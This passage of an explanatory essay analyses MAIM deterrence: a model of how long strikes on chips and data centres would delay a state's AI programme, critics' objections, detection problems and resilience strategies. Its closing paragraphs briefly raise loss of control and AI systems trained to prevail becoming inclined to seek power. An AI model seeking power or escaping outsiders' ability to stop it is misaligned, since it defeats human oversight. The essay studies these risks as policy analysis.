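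It is also uncertain how far away superintelligence is. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasts based on effective compute, including a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. If superintelligence is nearer than the strike model assumes, an attack on chip production today would come later in the process and so cause less delay than the model predicts.

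### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

Before an attack, a country's leading developer has only part of the country's computing power, and the model assumes that it uses 37% of that part to serve customers. After an attack, the government can take chips from other companies. In the model, it gives the leading developer 90% of the surviving computing power and 90% of all later additions, and the developer uses all of it for research and training. These changes nearly cancel the delay from the combined attack on computers and chip production.

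The shares help explain the cancellation. Suppose the leading developer starts with 20% of the country's computing power. It uses 63% of that for research and training, or 12.6% of the national total.

| Share of national computing power destroyed | Leader's research and training, no transfer | Leader's research and training, after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 45% |
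| 80% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 9% |

All the percentages are shares of the national total before the attack. With the transfer, the leading developer has more computing power for its own work than before unless the attack destroys more than 86% of the country's chips. In general, if the leader starts with a share x of the national total, it comes out ahead as long as the share destroyed is less than

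1 − 0.7x

If both the existing stock and later deliveries fall by 90%, the transfer leaves the leader with about 71% of the computing power it would have had for research and training without these losses. If its computing power still triples every year, the delay is less than four months, compared with 25 months without the transfer.

The top row shows why, in the model, China might speed up American AI for a while if it tried to slow it by cutting off the supply of chips. An attack on chip production alone leaves every existing computer working, so a government alarmed enough to centralise them could give its leading developer seven times as much computing power for research and training as before.

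These calculations favour the defender. They treat all chips as equally useful, but moving a run to an unfamiliar type of chip may take months of engineering, and many small clusters are worth less for pretraining than one big cluster. In the strike model, the government also completes the transfer in the same month as the attack. In practice it would first have to choose a developer, take the machines from their owners and decide which hospitals, banks and other businesses could keep theirs.

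The transfer also helps less when one developer already has a large share of the country's AI computers. If the leader started with 40% of the national total instead of 20%, the combined attack would delay it by about 11 months even after the transfer. A country that had centralised its computers before the attack would have none left to transfer.

### Which way the assumptions push the estimate

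The model assumes that the attacked country keeps investing as planned. The author acknowledges that attacks would frighten private investors and insurers, and suggests that a government might pay instead. Without that help, the delay would be longer than the model estimates, possibly much longer. For example, if investors halved later chip deliveries after a 90% loss of chips, the delay to a capability that was a year away would roughly triple.

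The estimates cover only computing power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, who also mentored the strike-model project, includes energy infrastructure among the things states might attack. If replacement chips arrived before the buildings and transformers they needed, the chips would sit idle and the delay would grow. Losing experienced staff, stored data or the only copies of an AI model would also lengthen it. Leaving out checkpoints is easier to justify, since a careful developer can keep copies elsewhere.

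Other assumptions make the delay look longer than it might be. By default, the leading developer gets no chips from other companies in its country, although it could probably rent some without a government order. The model also leaves out the possibility of renting large amounts of computing power from the defender's allies. An American developer would have more of these options than a Chinese one.

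The Chinese figures could be too high or too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's. That ratio is impossible if China has 14% of the world total, because the United States would then have 140%. Even if China has 9%, the United States would have 90%, leaving only 1% for all other countries.

Such errors affect the estimate of how far China is from the target, but not what it means to destroy 90% of a country's chips. If China has less computing power than the model assumes, it is further from the target, so destroying its present chips would delay it less and cutting off new ones would delay it more. More hidden or rented computing power would have the opposite effect. Destroying any given percentage of the chips would also be harder, since an attacker can't destroy computers it doesn't know about.

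### Other estimates

Astral Codex Ten also roughly estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. A country that permanently lost 90% of its computing power would have a tenth of what it had planned, so this estimate suggests a delay in the lower half of the strike model's range. The comparison is imperfect because American and Chinese developers learn from each other, which narrows the gap between them, while a leading country that lost its chips would have fewer new ideas to copy from anyone ahead of it.

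Critics of MAIM reached similar conclusions without a numerical model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many places will eventually let developers advance beyond the current frontier without big data centres. Even thorough attacks on large clusters would then stop working. The falling costs described in *how powerful ais get cheap* suggest how this could happen. In the early 2030s, a leading company might be able to afford the AI scientist it describes, and by the end of that decade training a comparable system might cost only a few million dollars.

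Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier development is exposed to attack because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to put underground, being so large and hot. The strike model also assumes that the hardware is vulnerable. Its results are less favourable to the attacker because, after the strikes, new chips arrive, algorithms improve and the surviving computers change hands.

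## Whether the delay is enough to deter

A threat of sabotage can discourage a state from racing only if the delay would make it lose something important, usually the chance to reach superintelligence first. A delay of a few weeks might be enough when two rivals are nearly level, but a state with a long lead could lose its largest data centre and still be ahead. Critics of MAIM think most delays an attacker could cause are too short to deter a state. Its defenders reply that the threat can make a rival develop AI more cautiously even if it doesn't stop the project.

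### How long the delay has to be

Sabotage can keep a state from finishing first only if the effective delay is longer than the state's lead. Suppose country A is on course to build superintelligence two months before country B, and sabotage by B would set A back three months. B would then finish a month before A. If A expects this, it has reason to negotiate instead of racing. With a two-year lead, however, A would still be 21 months ahead after the same attack, so the threat gives it little reason to change its plans.

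If B instead wants time for safety research before anyone builds superintelligence, the delay that matters is the delay to the world's first superintelligence, whoever builds it. The attack postpones that by the full three months if A is two years ahead, but by only two months if A is two months ahead, because B then finishes first.

Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. China would probably have to destroy more than one campus to erase that lead. If a developer's stock of chips triples every year and deliveries continue, the developer would have to lose about 73% of its chips just before reaching a capability to be delayed by six months. That is a far larger share than OpenAI or Anthropic had at any one site. This estimate ignores how much the loss of chips would slow research, so a smaller loss might be enough.

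Even a six-month delay to the front runner might not be enough to deter, because other leading American companies are close behind. If one of them were two months behind, the United States would lose only two months of its lead. To set the United States back further, China would have to delay all the leading companies or cut off the chips they all depend on.

A could also retaliate. If it delayed B by three months, A would recover its two-month lead and both countries would have lost three months. But equal damage might not deter B. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the American research organisation RAND compares a losing state to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

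David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has seen something like this exchange in strategy games about AI. Players acting for the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development altogether. He admits that the sample is small, and a game's outcome depends on how quickly its designers let the players recover.

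### Whether the target would recover too soon

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work reliably, because a country could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere. It could also spread a run over many sites or put computers underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years". They also argue that protecting a project against every form of attack would take a lot of time and effort and make the project less competitive.

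In the LessWrong strike model, losing chip production causes by far the longest delays, but mainly when the attack comes early. The threat to cut off chips is also indiscriminate, because China couldn't stop Taiwan's factories from supplying one dangerous American project without cutting off most of the world, including itself. The United States can restrict China's supply without using force, but it has already done much of this, so it has less left to threaten.

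Hendrycks and Khoja are also right that full protection would be expensive. Mueller points out that a state pays most of the cost before any attack, and that protecting some parts of an AI industry may achieve little if the attacker can target an unprotected part. American companies might resist measures that make them less efficient. But some useful protections are cheap, such as keeping an offline copy of a recent checkpoint.

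Cyberattacks that damage hardware may be harder to spread than Stuxnet suggests. Abecassis notes that a country's AI chips come in different types and belong to different organisations, and that operators could turn off the power before malware reached most of them. Even at Natanz, where one organisation ran thousands of similar machines, Stuxnet probably broke only about 11% of the centrifuges.

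Missiles could do more damage, but an attacker would need a great many of them to disable a country's AI industry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A single developer is an easier target, especially one as concentrated as SpaceXAI. The recovery objection is therefore weaker for a company than for a country, because a country can give the company's work, or its remaining chips, to another developer.

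### Whether sabotage costs more than stopping

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) concludes that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a rival, because giving in would leave it about as badly off as being attacked. The rival would lose its AI programme either way, so it may as well race and hope the attack fails.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let G be the gain from reaching superintelligence first, c the cost of trying, R the value of holding back, and H any further harm the attacker would do, for example to the power grid. Let p be the probability that sabotage delays the racing state long enough to cost it first place. Racing is then worth (1 − p)G − pH − c on average, and holding back is better if

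p > (G − c − R)/(G + H)

The table uses made-up values, with a gain of 100 and a cost of 1.

| Value of holding back | Further harm from an attack | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 30 | 0 | 69% |
| 0 | 50 | 66% |
| 30 | 50 | 46% |

The top row shows the situation that Rehman and colleagues describe. Holding back is worth nothing, so sabotage deters only if it is almost certain to succeed.

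Abecassis thinks that delay alone wouldn't be enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. To make racing unattractive, its rivals would probably have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI, which raises H but also the risk of a wider war. He allows that leaders are often cautious and might avoid a project that would probably fail, even if its average payoff looked good. But leaders who fear that a rival is about to dominate them may take risks they would normally refuse.

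Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if a rival keeps working towards superintelligence. They suggest making the strongest threats against especially dangerous methods, above all "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A rival could continue with safer methods. If it used the dangerous ones, other states would respond with increasingly serious interventions, and the rival would have to divert money from research to protection. If it still refused to negotiate, its hostile intentions would be clear and stronger action would be easier to justify.

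In the formula, this increases R. A state that holds back can now keep part of its programme, and it has less to fear from holding back if it expects its rivals to do the same. That largely answers the objection from Rehman and colleagues, provided the safer methods are good enough. But a developer that thinks automated research is the only way to stay ahead would gain little from being allowed to do everything else.

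Sabotage could also push a rival towards riskier methods. Iran responded to the 2021 attack on Natanz by enriching uranium to a higher level than before. An AI developer that had lost three months might try to make up the time by shortening its safety tests.

The attacker must also dare to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to provoke retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid with one. But if vague warnings do protect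 the grid, they could also protect American data centres from sabotage.

### Whether a rival would notice in time

An attacker has to notice a dangerous project, decide what to do and act before the project succeeds. Suppose its intelligence agencies need two months to discover that a rival has automated AI research, and its government needs another month to attack. If the automated research takes a year to produce superintelligence, the attack comes nine months before the project succeeds, but if the research takes three weeks, the attacker finds out too late.

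Abecassis considers it plausible that the process would be too fast for a rival to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks, and say that most projections put it at months to years. Research has so far sped up gradually, with AI making Anthropic's progress perhaps 1.7 times as fast by late 2026. That gives some support to the longer estimate, but researchers still do part of the work themselves, and progress could accelerate sharply once AI does all of it.

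Gradual progress creates a different problem, because a developer could automate its research a little at a time without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. If AI already makes research 1.7 times as fast, it is hard to say whether the threshold for an attack should be three times, ten times or something else. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can work this out through continuing talks.

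Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Progress in areas such as biology may be slow even with very intelligent AI, and new discoveries still need testing and manufacturing. If he is right, other states will have time to respond but less reason to attack, since no single step will let one country dominate the rest. He also warns that a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it. That is a serious objection to MAIM if progress is fast, but it matters much less if progress is gradual, as he expects.

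States may also misjudge how far a rival has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are fairly easy to watch but don't fully show a rival's progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much, and satellites can't detect them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

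A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and attack a project that didn't exist, or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. Arnold thinks the fear of missing a breakthrough could be especially dangerous. Each government might attack early because it expected the other to do the same.

Poor information also makes it hard to know how much delay is enough. A state that thinks it is two months behind might believe that a three-month delay would put it ahead. If it is really two years behind, it has risked a war and is still 21 months behind.

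More spying would help, but Arnold points out that the access a state needs to follow a rival's progress can also let it steal the rival's methods. He thinks spying is currently easier for China, because security at American companies is poor and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. But Chinese developers publish many of their models, which American analysts can study.

Inspections would give more reliable information, and supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is meant to secure them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with spying and become more precise as states agree to greater openness.

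Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the building of very large computing clusters. Other states could see these activities more easily, and cutting off chips would cause a longer delay at that stage. But the evidence of danger would be weaker, and countries would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

### Making sabotage less useful

Some of MAIM's critics would prefer to make attacks on AI projects less effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to help its AI industry withstand disruption and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled military forces. The strategy is meant to prevent a strategic disaster during the transition to AGI, however that transition goes, and to preserve American leaders' options afterwards. It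 isn't a plan for winning the AI race or slowing it down.

Mazarr proposes something similar under the name "Resilient Equilibrium", with more emphasis on restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch rival projects closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. At home, it would protect and spread out its AI infrastructure, strengthen other essential services and prepare the public for attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr accepts that promises alone wouldn't be enough because the two governments trust each other too little.

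Resilience shortens the delay an attacker can cause. As calculated earlier, losing 40% of its chips delays a developer by 3.7 months if the capability was within reach and deliveries continue. If the developer has spread its chips out so that the same strike destroys only 10%, the delay is about a month. A developer with a two-month lead would keep first place after the shorter delay but lose it after the longer one.

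An attacker would then have less to gain from a strike, and the developer would have less reason to strike first to protect its project. Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither could win by attacking first. He objects that MAIM instead bases stability on readiness to strike first. Mueller adds that most measures to protect AI projects give a state little new power to attack anyone, so they shouldn't frighten its rivals as much as new missiles would. Still, a state may try an attack that will probably fail if it has little to lose by trying. Resilience is therefore likely to discourage missile strikes more than hacking.

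Hendrycks and Khoja think resilience could make war more likely. They warn that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their models. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one data centre could start a nuclear crisis. The period before the protection is finished is also dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose its chance to disrupt a project may do so while it still can.

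For this reason, some supporters of MAIM want states to keep their projects vulnerable on purpose. A comment defending the proposal on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated even when technology no longer requires it. Mueller doubts that this would be easy in the United States, where many private companies own the data centres. He also notes that the more a state protects its AI industry, the less it can reassure rivals by leaving that industry exposed. Mazarr's plan has the same difficulty, because it combines public reassurance with hiding parts of the AI infrastructure.

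Whether resilience calms a rival probably depends on what the rival expects to happen if it loses. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies build AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. Mazarr says that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. A government with that view has little reason to turn to missiles when hacking stops working. If it came to believe that losing would be permanent, taking away its milder options would be much more dangerous.

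If the danger is loss of control, resilience has another drawback, because a project that can survive sabotage by a hostile state is also harder for outsiders to stop when its AI is becoming dangerous. A delay could give researchers time to make AI safer, even if it didn't change who was ahead. But *Against racing to AGI* notes that a long standoff might encourage states to train AI systems to prevail over their enemies, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. The paper leaves open whether deterrence would make misaligned AI more or less dangerous on balance.
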